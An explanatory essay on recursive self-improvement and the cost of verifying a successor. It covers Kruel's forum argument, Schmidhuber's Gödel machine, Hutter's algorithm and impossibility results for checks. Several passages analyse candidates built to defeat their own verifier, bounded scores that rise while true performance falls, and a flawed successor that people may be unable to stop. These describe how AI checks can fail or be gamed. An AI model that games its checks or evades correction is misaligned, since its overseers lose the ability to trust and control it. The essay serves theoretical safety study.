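# Recursive self-improvement and the cost of verifying a successor

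## The argument that checking uses up the gain

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system gets better at designing systems like itself and then uses the improved version to design the next one. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed it since the 1960s, mostly because of how fast it might go, but have paid less attention to the resources it requires. Before a new design replaces an old one, something has to establish that the new one is better, and that takes time, computation and sometimes materials.

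*Self-modification* means that a system changes its own program or replaces itself with a program it has designed. The *incumbent* is the version now running. The *successor* is the proposed new version, which may be a rewrite of the same program or a separately built machine. *Verification* is any proof, simulation or test used to establish that a successor has a required property.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of where self-modification might lead. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. (Bibliographies disagree about the year; History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates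 the Concept of the Technological Singularity* gives 1965.) Good infers a run of better machines directly from the ability to design them, without including a step in which the machine checks whether a design is better or considering how much work checking would take.

### What there is to verify

"Better" can refer to at least three properties, and people often get confused about how much work verification takes because they switch between these meanings. For example, an incumbent system might sort a million records every day and have just written a new sorting routine.

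One property is correctness, which only makes sense relative to a specification, a precise statement of what the program has to do. For sorting, the specification fits in a sentence: the output must be in order and contain exactly the records that went in.

Two correct sorting routines can differ greatly in efficiency. To sort a million records, a crude routine that compares every record with every other needs about 500 billion comparisons, while one that repeatedly merges sorted lists needs about 20 million. But which is faster depends on the workload and the hardware, and the crude routine may well be faster on a list of ten.

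A sorting routine has no goals, but an incumbent might also rewrite the part of itself that ranks plans. The successor might then do every listed task correctly and faster than before, yet choose differently in a situation nobody thought to list. An incumbent that cares about its present goals therefore has a reason to check that the successor keeps them. This check doesn't establish that the goals are good, so an incumbent with harmful goals could verify its successor flawlessly and still pass the harm on.

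These properties need not be equally hard to verify. Timing a successor on a typical day's work gives some evidence of how efficiently it does that work. Correctness on every possible input is a much larger claim, and it isn't even clear what a specification for goals would look like.

### The exchange of November 2010

The argument that verification could use up the gains of self-improvement appeared briefly in an online forum discussion in November 2010. The discussion opened with a different argument. A self-described AI researcher argued that an intelligence explosion was unlikely because, as a rule of thumb, each equal step in capability requires doubling the resources.

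His clearest example was chess. Each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to a chess program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Go programs later followed the same pattern. Some older ones, built on hand-coded knowledge, gained nothing from faster processors, but a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, let programs use extra computation to play better. He found the same pattern in rockets, animal brains and software development, where a second year of work makes a noticeable difference but a single day added to the first year does not. Human evolution fit less well, because a roughly threefold increase in brain size brought an enormous jump in ability. He explained this as a one-time gain, possible because the ape brain was already highly developed and lacked one component, symbolic thought.

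Several commenters pointed out that the Elo scale is itself logarithmic, which makes the chess example weaker evidence than it looks. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If each doubling of computation adds 60 points, it multiplies the stronger program's odds by $10^{60/400}\approx 1.41$, so the odds grow roughly as the square root of the computation. The same program shows a logarithmic return when one measures rating and a power law when one measures odds, so what counts as an equal step in capability depends on the scale.

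When pressed on this, the writer settled on the power-law reading. He pointed to chip design, where each generation of computers helps to design the next and repeated doublings of input had produced repeated doublings of output. On that reading, feeding the output back in gives steady exponential growth, and he was arguing only against faster growth. Critics answered that chip design is a poor test because its slowest step still depends on human engineers, whom the new chips do not improve. That seems right, and it makes the rule an observation about processes that involve people.

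Alexander Kruel, commenting as XiXiDu, raised the issue of verification. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) identifies him by both names and collects the interviews on AI risk that he published from 2011 to 2013. Kruel asked whether an intelligence can simulate itself, whether self-modification is practical without simulations to show that goals stay stable, and whether building an improved version requires a proof of "friendliness", the forum's word for having goals that are safe for humanity. Another participant asked why he thought this was relevant to the doubling rule.

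He answered that if a system has to prove or simulate each successor first, it needs considerable resources to do so. It would have to acquire them slowly, because acquiring them quickly would take the very improvement it does not yet have the resources to check. Its ability to improve itself therefore does not help it get those resources.

A year later, in 2011, Kruel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* repeated the reasoning in nearly the same words, with manufacturing rather than verification as the obstacle in that passage. Without advanced nanotechnology, he wrote, a system would have to work through existing industry, for instance by buying shares in chip makers, and would depend on people for many tasks. In both versions, a system needs the gains from improvement in order to improve, but evidence about manufacturing does little to settle the argument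 about proofs.

### The premises, separated

Kruel did not number his steps, and he left one of them unstated. Laid out in order, the argument is:

1. A system must verify a successor before it builds it.
2. The cost of verifying a successor rises with the successor's ability.
3. The gains from self-modification cannot cover that cost.
4. So growth waits on resources from outside the system.

The word "must" in the first premise describes what a careful system would do, or what careful people would require of it. A system may be physically able to install an unverified successor, and the argument doesn't apply to one that is willing to take that risk or too crude to notice it.

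Later in the discussion, Kruel gave a reason for premise 2. He had expected that no intelligence could conclusively verify one a level above it without first building new tools and infrastructure, much as humans needed science, industry and finally computers before they could prove some modern theorems. The analogy is somewhat persuasive, but a more able program is not always harder to verify. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game is short, and a competent programmer could prove it correct, though it is useless because no computer could finish the search. The programs that are hard to verify are probably those that get similar results with far less computation, through shortcuts whose reliability is not obvious. If so, the difficulty of verification rises with the cleverness of the shortcuts, and only loosely with ability.

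The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is unstated. Premise 3 does not follow just because verification takes more computation with each successor. If the computation needed for verification doubles each time while the computation saved triples, the savings eventually exceed what verification uses; with the rates reversed, they eventually fall short. Kruel's wording also treats self-improvement as a single large change. The incumbent in the sorting example could start with a small change that takes little computation to check, then use the computation it saves to check the next one. Whether it could keep doing this depends on quantities that nobody in the discussion tried to estimate.

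There was little to estimate them with. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later attempt to analyze Good's thesis in economic terms, quotes a 2010 survey in which Anders Sandberg found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur.

Kruel's 2011 essay adds one consequence that the numbered version omits. If an increase in intelligence would take more resources than it returns, a rational system might not wait for outside resources. It might instead keep its current intelligence and pursue its existing goals, or acquire something else, such as better sensors. This is a stronger conclusion than slow growth, because the system would choose not to increase its intelligence at all.

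### The replies

The participant who had questioned Kruel readily accepted premise 1. He thought self-modification without proof would be very foolish, and that there were more basic things to prove than goal stability. But he disputed how much effort verification would take. He argued that checking a proof is a different task from finding one, and that if a well-written program comes with a proof that it does what its author intended, a machine can check that proof with almost trivial effort.

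For comparison, finding the two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 times 97 gives that number. Kruel at first took the reply to mean that checking *code* is trivial, and said that in that case his questions had been beside the point. The other participant corrected him, saying that only checking a supplied proof is easy. If the code comes without a proof, somebody has to find one, and that can take a great deal of work.

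The reply therefore depends on someone supplying proofs, and the participant suggested that the program's designer could. He argued that a designer who writes a program for a purpose generally has reasons to expect it to work, and can turn those reasons into a proof. He also conjectured that for every correct program there is a provably correct one that does the same job with only slightly more resources. If that is true, and if a system can find those programs, then much of the work of verification becomes part of the work of design. He offered the conjecture as a reasonable guess and gave no argument for it.

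Kruel then asked whether the checker also needs checking, and so on without end. A doctoral student in program verification answered that tools such as Coq and HOL, which help people write formal proofs, confine the checking to a small core that humans can inspect directly. This ends the regress at a point where establishing trust takes fairly little work.

Kruel had asked about goals, but the replies were about whether code was correct. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets a specification, but not that the specification captures what the incumbent, or anyone else, cares about. That gap is negligible for a sorting routine, but it may be most of the problem for the part of a system that ranks plans. If so, easy proof checking reduces only the smaller part of the work of verifying a successor.

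The same participant also dismissed simulation as a substitute for proof, because nobody can run a simulation on every possible input. This is true even for tiny programs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion trials a second would take some $10^{22}$ years. Kruel came to a similar view, and by 2012 he was arguing that a system could not predict what improved versions of itself would do by running them in a sandbox. If anything, this point helps his original argument, because it removes what might have been an easier way to satisfy premise 1, at least for anyone who insists on certainty. A system that needs only good odds could still learn a lot from testing a sample of inputs.

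In the last reply, the participant granted that Kruel might be right about a single AI limited to the resources it started with, but asked why anyone should assume it couldn't get more. The participant thus accepted that growth depends on outside resources but denied that this matters much, because such resources are available. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the argument to show that an intelligence explosion cannot happen. It does not answer Kruel's argument in the case of *fixed resources*, where a system has only its initial hardware, energy and data.

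He also doubted that one machine would rewrite itself. He imagined many AIs, none of them dominant, that build next-generation machines and prove them friendly before those machines get any significant power. This implicitly changes premise 1, because verification has to come before a successor gets power but can happen after it is built. Builders could then examine and test the actual machine, which may take fewer resources than proving facts about a design on paper, though they would also have to build some machines that fail.

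Neither side said much about delay. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on the generation time, which is the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop. On his analysis, growth can approach a vertical asymptote only if that time rapidly approaches zero. Verification is part of the loop, so if every successor needed at least a week of checking, such growth would be impossible even with unlimited hardware, though exponential growth would still be possible.

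### The order in which to test the premises

Premise 1 should be assessed first, separately for correctness, efficiency and goals. If a careful system can accept less than proof for some of these, or if no check could give it the guarantee it wants, that changes which resources need to be measured. Premise 2 should be assessed next, separately for proof, simulation and testing, because it matters little that one method takes a lot of resources if another method is adequate. After that, a reader can ask how much of this checking is worth doing.

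Premise 3 can be tested only then, because it compares the gains with the resources verification requires, which the earlier steps have to establish. The step to outside resources comes last. Real AI developers do buy more hardware, but their growth would look much the same whether they used the new machines for verification or for something else, so it is a poor place to start.

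## Requiring a proof before every change: the Gödel machine

The strictest way to verify a successor is to forbid every change that the system has not first proved worthwhile. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, designed a system around this rule in *Gödel Machines* (2003; fifth version, December 2006). He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine contains a formal description of itself and looks for proofs that rewriting its program would serve its goal better than leaving the program alone. The design helps in judging Kruel's argument because it specifies how the proof search divides its time, so one can calculate how much time the search needs.

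### The parts of the machine

The machine's program, which Schmidhuber calls $p$, has two parts that share the processor. The *solver* does the ordinary work, such as sorting a million records a day, and can be any program, including a bad one. The *proof searcher* looks for improvements and may rewrite the solver, itself, or how the two share processor time.

The machine lives for $T$ time steps. Its whole memory at a given step is $s$, and the state of the world around it is $Env$. Its goal is a utility function, typically

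$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{time}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ is the expected value under a probability distribution $\mu$ over the environment's responses. So $u$ is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. Computing uses up steps, so time spent on future searching counts against the machine's utility.

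The searcher needs axioms to prove anything about $u$, and the designer has to supply them. Some describe the hardware, such as the rule that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless a certain bit signals a jump. Others specify the resources each instruction uses and the reward for each input, or restrict how the environment can behave. Those restrictions can be very loose, requiring only that the environment follow some computable probability distribution, or tight enough to make it fully predictable. The designer also adds ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, the utility function, and the initial contents of memory, including $p$ itself. A program can contain its own description by including a routine that prints the whole program, and Schmidhuber relies on the same trick.

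The searcher tries *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. A technique can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which append an axiom or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, so it cannot write an invalid proof. Checking therefore takes almost no computation, and nearly all the computation goes into finding the proof. Another instruction lets a technique read part of the memory and record its contents as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. The technique also writes the candidate rewrite, a program called *switchprog*, which can replace any or all of $p$.

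### The target theorem

An instruction called *check* looks at the last line of the proof. The machine hands control to *switchprog* only if that line has this form:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

The *switchbit* is a single bit that determines whether *switchprog* runs, and the symbol $\oplus$ means "the same memory, but with this bit set as shown". In words, the machine can expect more reward over the rest of its lifetime if it runs *switchprog* at time $t_1$ than if it leaves $p$ running. The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If too little time remains before $t_1$, the machine does not switch.

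Both sides of the inequality use the present utility function. The machine may rewrite that function, but only after proving that the new one is better by the old one's standard. This protects the machine's goals from being replaced just because a new function would assign larger rewards, though somebody must first write those goals as a formula.

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version, with $\geq$ in place of $>$, in which the machine switches as soon as it has proved that a change will not make things worse. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to plan the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now and work out the details later. He suggests that limited rewrites like this one will often be easier to justify than total ones.

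### Why a proved switch beats waiting

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem addresses the worry that a machine that accepts the first improvement it can prove could get stuck with a mediocre one. He concludes that, if the utility function is formalizable and the axioms are consistent, switching because of a proved target theorem always has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

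Leaving $p$ as it is still allows today's solver to be replaced later, because $p$ includes the searcher, which would keep looking and would carry out any later rewrite it proved useful. The candidate therefore has to beat a right-hand side of the inequality that already includes the value of those later rewrites.

Suppose a rewrite would save the sorting machine 100 hours of computation over its life but delete the searcher. If the searcher would otherwise soon find a rewrite that saves 150 hours, the target theorem is false for the 100-hour rewrite, so the machine cannot prove it from true axioms. The theorem is much more likely to hold for a rewrite that saves the same 100 hours and keeps the searcher, because the machine could take the smaller saving now and still find the larger one.

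The left-hand side likewise includes everything the new program will do, including its own later rewrites. A proof that the switch is beneficial therefore covers those rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a separate level of proof for improvements to its method of improvement.

The guarantee is "global" only relative to the axioms, the resources left and the search procedure the machine started with. This guarantee also makes the target theorem harder to prove, because the searcher has to establish something about what its own future search would achieve without running it.

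Schmidhuber answers that a proof only has to establish which utility is larger, without computing either one. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes negligible time to install, proving it worthwhile may be easy. That seems plausible for pure speedups. It is less clear how the machine would handle a successor that is better at some tasks and worse at others, since the comparison then depends on which tasks will come up.

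### The cost that drops out

Both sides of the target theorem start at $t_1$, so the resources the machine used searching before $t_1$ cancel out. This is the right way to decide what to do next, since no choice can recover those resources. But Kruel's argument is about whether the gains from self-modification outweigh all the resources used for checking, including the search. The optimality theorem doesn't address this, because it compares switching with further searching rather than comparing a Gödel machine with the same solver running alone and never searching.

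There is also generally no way to tell beforehand whether the search will be worthwhile. Until the machine finds a proof, it is unclear how long finding one will take, or whether one exists (some true improvements have no proof). The machine could in principle prove that it should search less. Schmidhuber lists changing how the solver and searcher share time as one of the simplest possible rewrites, and he expects that in some dull environments the machine would delete its searcher altogether. But these changes are rewrites too, so the machine needs a proof before it can make them. A Gödel machine that never proves anything useful will keep running the search until the end of its life.

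In a paper for *Artificial General Intelligence*, the conference volume that Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011) edited, Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, discussed the computing time used by the proof searcher. They wrote that before the first rewrite, the searcher does little except use a fixed share of the processor, say 50 percent, and that running everything on a machine twice as fast easily makes up for this. They concluded that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless.

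This assumes that the faster machine requires no extra resources. With fixed resources, there is no faster machine to move to, and the sorting routine runs at half speed. As long as the searcher keeps its half of the resources, a rewrite has to double the solver's speed just to match the old solver running alone.

### What the search costs

Generating every possible proof in order of size takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof sought. Schmidhuber's initial searcher instead goes through proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, because a short program can sometimes write a long proof. It assigns each technique $w$ a probability $P(w)$ that falls as the program gets longer. A technique written in $l$ bits has $P(w)=2^{-l}$.

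The searcher then works in phases. In phase $i$ it runs every technique with $P(w)\geq 2^{-i}$, stops each one after $2^i P(w)$ steps, and erases the temporary results. Each phase allows a technique twice as many steps as the phase before, and a technique of $l$ bits gets about $2^{-l}$ of the total time. The method adapts *universal search*, which Leonid Levin introduced in 1973.

If a technique needs $f$ steps to produce the proof and gets $2^{-l}$ of the time, the search takes about $2^l f$ steps. Schmidhuber states this as $O(f(k))$, where $k$ measures how difficult the proof is. The $O$ notation leaves out constant factors, including $2^l$, which doesn't depend on $k$. For a machine that has to run the search, though, this constant accounts for nearly all of the computation.

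Suppose that $l=30$ and that the technique takes 1,000 steps to write its proof. The search takes about $1{,}000\times 2^{30}\approx 1.1\times10^{12}$ steps. If the rewrite saves one fifth of the solver's work, it saves more steps than the search used only if more than about $5.4\times10^{12}$ steps of work remain. Both figures double each time $l$ increases by one, if the technique's running time stays the same. The times below assume a processor that performs a billion steps a second and does nothing else.

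| Length of technique | Search | Remaining work needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 18 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 40 bits | 13 days | 64 days |
| 60 bits | 36,500 years | 183,000 years |

These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because the searcher restarts every technique in each phase, which can roughly double the computing time. A 30-bit technique is also very short. In a language with 64 instructions, each instruction takes six bits, so 30 bits hold five instructions and 60 bits hold ten. The technique must use these instructions both to construct the rewrite and to prove that it is useful, though it can copy code already in memory.

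Suppose that, in this example, only $2\times10^{12}$ steps of work remain when the 30-bit technique succeeds. Switching saves $4\times10^{11}$ steps and requires almost no further computation, so the target theorem is true and the machine should switch, even though it has already used more than twice as many steps on searching as it will ever save.

Later searches may take far fewer steps than the first. Schmidhuber suggests keeping each successful technique in memory and spending half of the next search on programs that begin with the most recent one. If the next proof needs a 40-bit technique when the search starts from scratch but only 10 more bits when it starts from the old technique, and the proof again takes 1,000 steps to write, the search falls from about $10^{15}$ steps to about two million. This kind of reuse has some experimental support. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, reported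 that a related program learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks, with help from solutions it had already found to simpler problems. That program had a large advantage over a machine that must prove how a rewrite will affect all its future operation, because it could check its solutions quickly.

Reuse is a problem for the premise that each successor is harder to verify than the last, because proofs could become easier to find as the machine accumulates techniques. But reuse only helps after the first success. The designer can make that first success easier by adding useful theorems to the axioms, though people would then be doing part of the proving in advance. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems to add.

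### The constant in Hutter's algorithm

Marcus Hutter published what he called the fastest and shortest algorithm for all well-defined problems in 2002, and it is the closest relative of the Gödel machine. As Schmidhuber describes it, the algorithm takes a formal definition of a function $f$, such as the function that splits an integer into its prime factors, together with an input $x$. It goes through proofs in order of size, looking for programs that provably compute $f$ for every input within a provable time limit. Meanwhile it spends most of its time running whichever program has the best proven limit for $x$. Its running time satisfies

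$$T(x)\leq (1+\varepsilon)\,t(x)+c_f$$

where $t(x)$ is the time of the fastest program that provably computes $f$, $\varepsilon$ can be any positive number, and $c_f$ depends on $f$ but not on $x$.

On large enough inputs, the algorithm is almost as fast as the best provable program, and the time spent on the proof search is all in the constant $c_f$. Schmidhuber puts the constant slowdowns in methods of this kind at typically far more than $10^{1000}$. A search that takes time proportional to $2^l$ for a program of $l$ bits reaches a factor of $10^{1000}$ at about 3,300 bits, or roughly 415 characters of plain text. No physical computer could run for that many steps, so no input will be large enough in practice to make such a constant unimportant.

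The Gödel machine improves on this because it can rewrite its own proof searcher, while Hutter's is fixed, and its utility function counts every step. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that only has to press a lever repeatedly to get reward, but whose initial solver begins with an enormous setup phase. With suitable axioms, a short proof could establish that the machine should skip the setup and start pressing. When such proofs exist, the machine can avoid a huge constant, but until it finds the first one, it depends on an initial searcher that also has a large constant.

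### Attempts to build one

As far as Steunebrink and Schmidhuber knew in 2011, nobody had built a full Gödel machine. When they tried to build one, they found problems in the original specification. The utility function adds up rewards over future time steps, but a program doesn't list what it will be doing at each step. The target theorem includes *switchbit* but not the program that the bit triggers. The specification also left unclear how the machine's memory should encode the environment, the rewards and the machine's lifespan.

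They rewrote the theorem with *continuations*, a device from programming languages that represents what a program is going to do next:

$$u_{\bar s}\big(s,\{\text{wait until } t;\ \textit{switchprog}\}\big) \;>\; u_{\bar s}\big(s,\{\textit{scheduler}\}\big)$$

The *scheduler* is the routine that alternates between solver and searcher, so the right-hand side again means carrying on as before. The state being evaluated is $s$, and $\bar s$ is the state of the machine evaluating it. The utility function has to come from $\bar s$, because if it came from $s$, a rewrite could change the goal and then be scored by the new one.

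The new version allows different ways of searching for a proof. A machine can generate theorems until one has the right form, or it can write a candidate first and then run both alternatives on a copy of its own state until it establishes which is better or runs out of time. Running the alternatives is close to simulation, so the distinction between proof and simulation is not very sharp in practice.

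Two years later, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Steunebrink about his progress in the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system in which a running program can inspect and change itself. Sleight divides execution into very small blocks and can interrupt between any two of them, so it can start an inspection at about 50 million points a second on an ordinary desktop computer. He considered this part of the problem solved.

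He was still working on a formal description of how the system's own programs behave, which the proofs depend on. He thought that Löb's theorem, which restricts what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, might be an obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would handle a running program that has limited resources and contains the prover itself. In the interview he reported no rewrite that the machine had found and proved useful. The project gave good evidence that a program can have detailed access to itself on ordinary hardware, but it didn't measure how much computation a successful proof search takes.

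### From proof to experience

In 2013, Steunebrink already doubted that someone could write an "ultimate algorithm", start it and wait for it to improve itself. He expected that people would have to spend a lot of time with a growing system, test it now and then as schools test children, and correct it where necessary. He said he was hedging his bets by working on both approaches.

His other project was an architecture called AERA. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), whose co-authors include Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, describes a machine that starts from a small seed program and improves while it works by building models of itself and its environment from experience. Because the machine learns from the results of its actions, its designers do not have to specify all its circumstances in advance.

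In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber argued against concentrating on proof. They complained that researchers usually start with a system and a candidate modification, then ask whether the system can prove the modification beneficial and safe. They thought it much more important to ask how a system comes up with a candidate and how to build a system that can evaluate one. They called their alternative *experience-based AI*, or EXPAI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, supported the project with a recommended grant of $196,650 (Kumar, *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, 2016).

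This complaint applies directly to the Gödel machine. It finds candidate rewrites through the same nearly blind search as its proofs, and each bit needed to describe a rewrite doubles the search. If the machine could use experience to find a promising rewrite, it would only need to search for the proof. Experience could therefore reduce the computation a proof-based system needs too, and the two approaches are less opposed than the 2016 paper may suggest.

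Steunebrink gave further reasons in an article by the Future of Life Institute. Designers cannot describe the environment in all its complexity or foresee every environment the system will meet, and the system will not have enough energy, time or input to act optimally. A proof about one set of circumstances may not apply to another.

Schmidhuber had anticipated part of this. He answered people who doubted that formal proof made sense in an uncertain world by saying that one can put the uncertainty into the axioms and prove statements about expected reward. This works in theory, but the designer must then decide how much to assume about the environment. Narrower assumptions probably support more proofs that a particular rewrite will increase expected reward, but they are less likely to be true, so the proofs may not apply to the machine's actual environment. Given the arithmetic above, I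 think Steunebrink's point about resources is the strongest of his reasons, because it holds even when the axioms are perfect.

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues used what they called the success-story algorithm, which lets a program modify itself and periodically undoes modifications that have not led to faster reward. Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method only measures whether past changes have helped. However, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that working self-improving systems have replaced the proof requirement with statistical approximations.

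A system that learns from experience can install a change before it knows whether the change is good, so it avoids the $2^l$ search for a proof. But it spends time running bad changes and has to be able to undo them. Steunebrink warned Muehlhauser that undoing a bad change may not always be possible, since an agent that modifies its own software can disable itself, and people may be unable to stop a separate successor that is flawed but powerful.

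## What no check can guarantee

A system cannot get some guarantees about a successor, however much computation it uses. Logicians and computer scientists proved most of the relevant theorems between 1936 and 1967. These theorems affect Kruel's argument in a slightly odd way, because a system that lacks the computation for a difficult check can gather more, but when a check is impossible, it has to do without the guarantee or accept a weaker one.

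Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is the broadest of these limits. It concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can always finish and correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program sorts every list correctly. Take any program $M$ and input $w$, and write a routine that runs $M$ on $w$, ignores the result, and then sorts its list by a method known to work. The routine sorts correctly if $M$ eventually stops, but never reaches the sorting step if $M$ runs forever. Checking the routine would therefore determine whether $M$ stops on $w$. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

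Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. It also doesn't rule out verifying a particular program, and people have proved many sorting routines correct. The programs a system has to judge might therefore all be ones it can verify.

### A candidate that defeats its own check

That hope is less safe when the process that proposes successors can take the check into account. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) give a simple model of this in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. A check $V(p,q)$ takes an incumbent program $p$ and a candidate $q$, always halts, and outputs 1 to accept the candidate or 0 to reject it. A program's score $J$ is 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The candidate is an improvement if it has the higher score. A check is *sound* if it never accepts a non-improvement, and *complete* if it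 never rejects an improvement.

Their Theorem 1 is that no check can be both. Let the incumbent output 0, so that its score is 0. Then construct a candidate that runs the check on itself and outputs the opposite of the verdict:

$$q(0)=1-V(p,q)$$

If the check accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the check is unsound. If the check rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the check is incomplete. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that $q$ can run the check on its own code. The argument assumes that the check always halts, because otherwise $q$ might never get a verdict.

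The same construction works for any score that depends only on a program's outputs, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem and that their techniques are classical. They add an explicit candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. They also published a version of the main proofs that the proof assistant Lean can check.

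Theorem 2 shows that a system also can't do the easier task of searching a list of proposals and returning one improvement whenever the list contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. The list in the proof begins with a candidate that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, followed by endless copies of the incumbent. The first candidate is therefore an improvement only if the searcher doesn't pick it, and nothing else on the list is an improvement, so the searcher fails either way.

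Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a check flips coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. If it halts for every sequence of flips, an ordinary program can run all the sequences and take the majority answer, and that program is the kind of check that Theorem 1 excludes. Hiding the check from the proposer helps somewhat, because a proposer that can't see the check can't easily write the candidate that defeats it. But that candidate still exists, and a proposer may learn to predict the check from its past decisions. The theorems do not cover a check that consults a person.

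A check can be sound or complete, but not both. A check that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts only candidates with a valid proof of improvement is sound and much more useful. Moser and colleagues show that a proof-based check such as the Gödel machine's must miss infinitely many improvements. A machine could go through all possible proofs and list every pair of programs that the check would accept. But no machine can list every true improvement, because some incumbents score 0 by running forever, and nobody can confirm that by waiting.

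This argument is weaker than it sounds for the score it uses. If the incumbent is known to score 0, every true improvement has a proof, namely a record of the candidate halting and outputting 1. But if the score requires correct answers on every input, as it would for a sorting routine, some true improvements have no proof even when the incumbent's score is known.

### What bounded tests recover

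The construction fails if the score has a time limit. Let $J_T$ be 1 only if the program outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and let the searcher consider only the first $B$ proposals, with a limit on how long it waits for each one. It can then run every candidate for $T$ steps and return the first that beats the incumbent. Under these limits it never returns a non-improvement, and it finds an improvement if there is one among the proposals it receives in time. (How much such exhaustive runs cost is a separate matter.)

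The self-referring candidate is now harmless. It has to run the searcher inside itself, and the searcher takes more than $T$ steps because it runs candidates for $T$ steps. So the candidate times out and scores 0.

These guarantees cover only the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues show that a chain of accepted updates can raise that score at every step while the true score falls. Suppose the first program solves all ten tasks but exceeds the time limit on each. Each update then brings one slow success within the limit and turns another slow success into a failure.

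| Updates | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The chain involves no self-reference and no attempt to fool the check. It is a failure only if late answers have value. If they are useless, the bounded score was the right measure and the system has improved. If they have some value, an occasional test with a longer time limit, which the paper suggests as a remedy, would reveal the loss. It is still an open question how quickly such losses could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

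### Trusting a successor that reasons by proof

A different limit applies when the successor makes its own decisions. An incumbent can't predict everything a more capable successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as capable. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called reasoning under this constraint *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Such reasoning is possible to some extent, just as a spectator can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting a single move. For this, the incumbent needs an argument about how the successor chooses its actions.

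For systems that act only on proofs, one argument seems obvious. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action serves the goal, and whatever it proves is true, so its actions will serve the goal. The trouble is in the middle step. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal system $S$ includes ordinary arithmetic, then for any claim $A$,

$$\text{if } S \text{ proves "if } S \text{ proves } A\text{, then } A\text{"},\ \text{then } S \text{ proves } A.$$

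A consistent proof system $S$ can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that $S$ can prove "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$" only when it can already prove $A$. If $A$ is a false statement such as $0=1$, then "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$" amounts to the claim that $S$ is consistent, and $S$ can't prove that claim by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

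Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff concluded in a 2013 draft that an incumbent that approves successors by proof cannot in general approve one that reasons with the same axioms. They named this the *Löbian obstacle* to self-modification. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a simple example. A machine may perform some action once it has verified a sentence $A_0$, and it builds an assistant that uses the same formal system to look for a proof. The assistant reports that it has proved $A_0$, but the machine still can't act, because it may conclude only that $A_0$ is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check each line, even though it can already be sure that the check will succeed.

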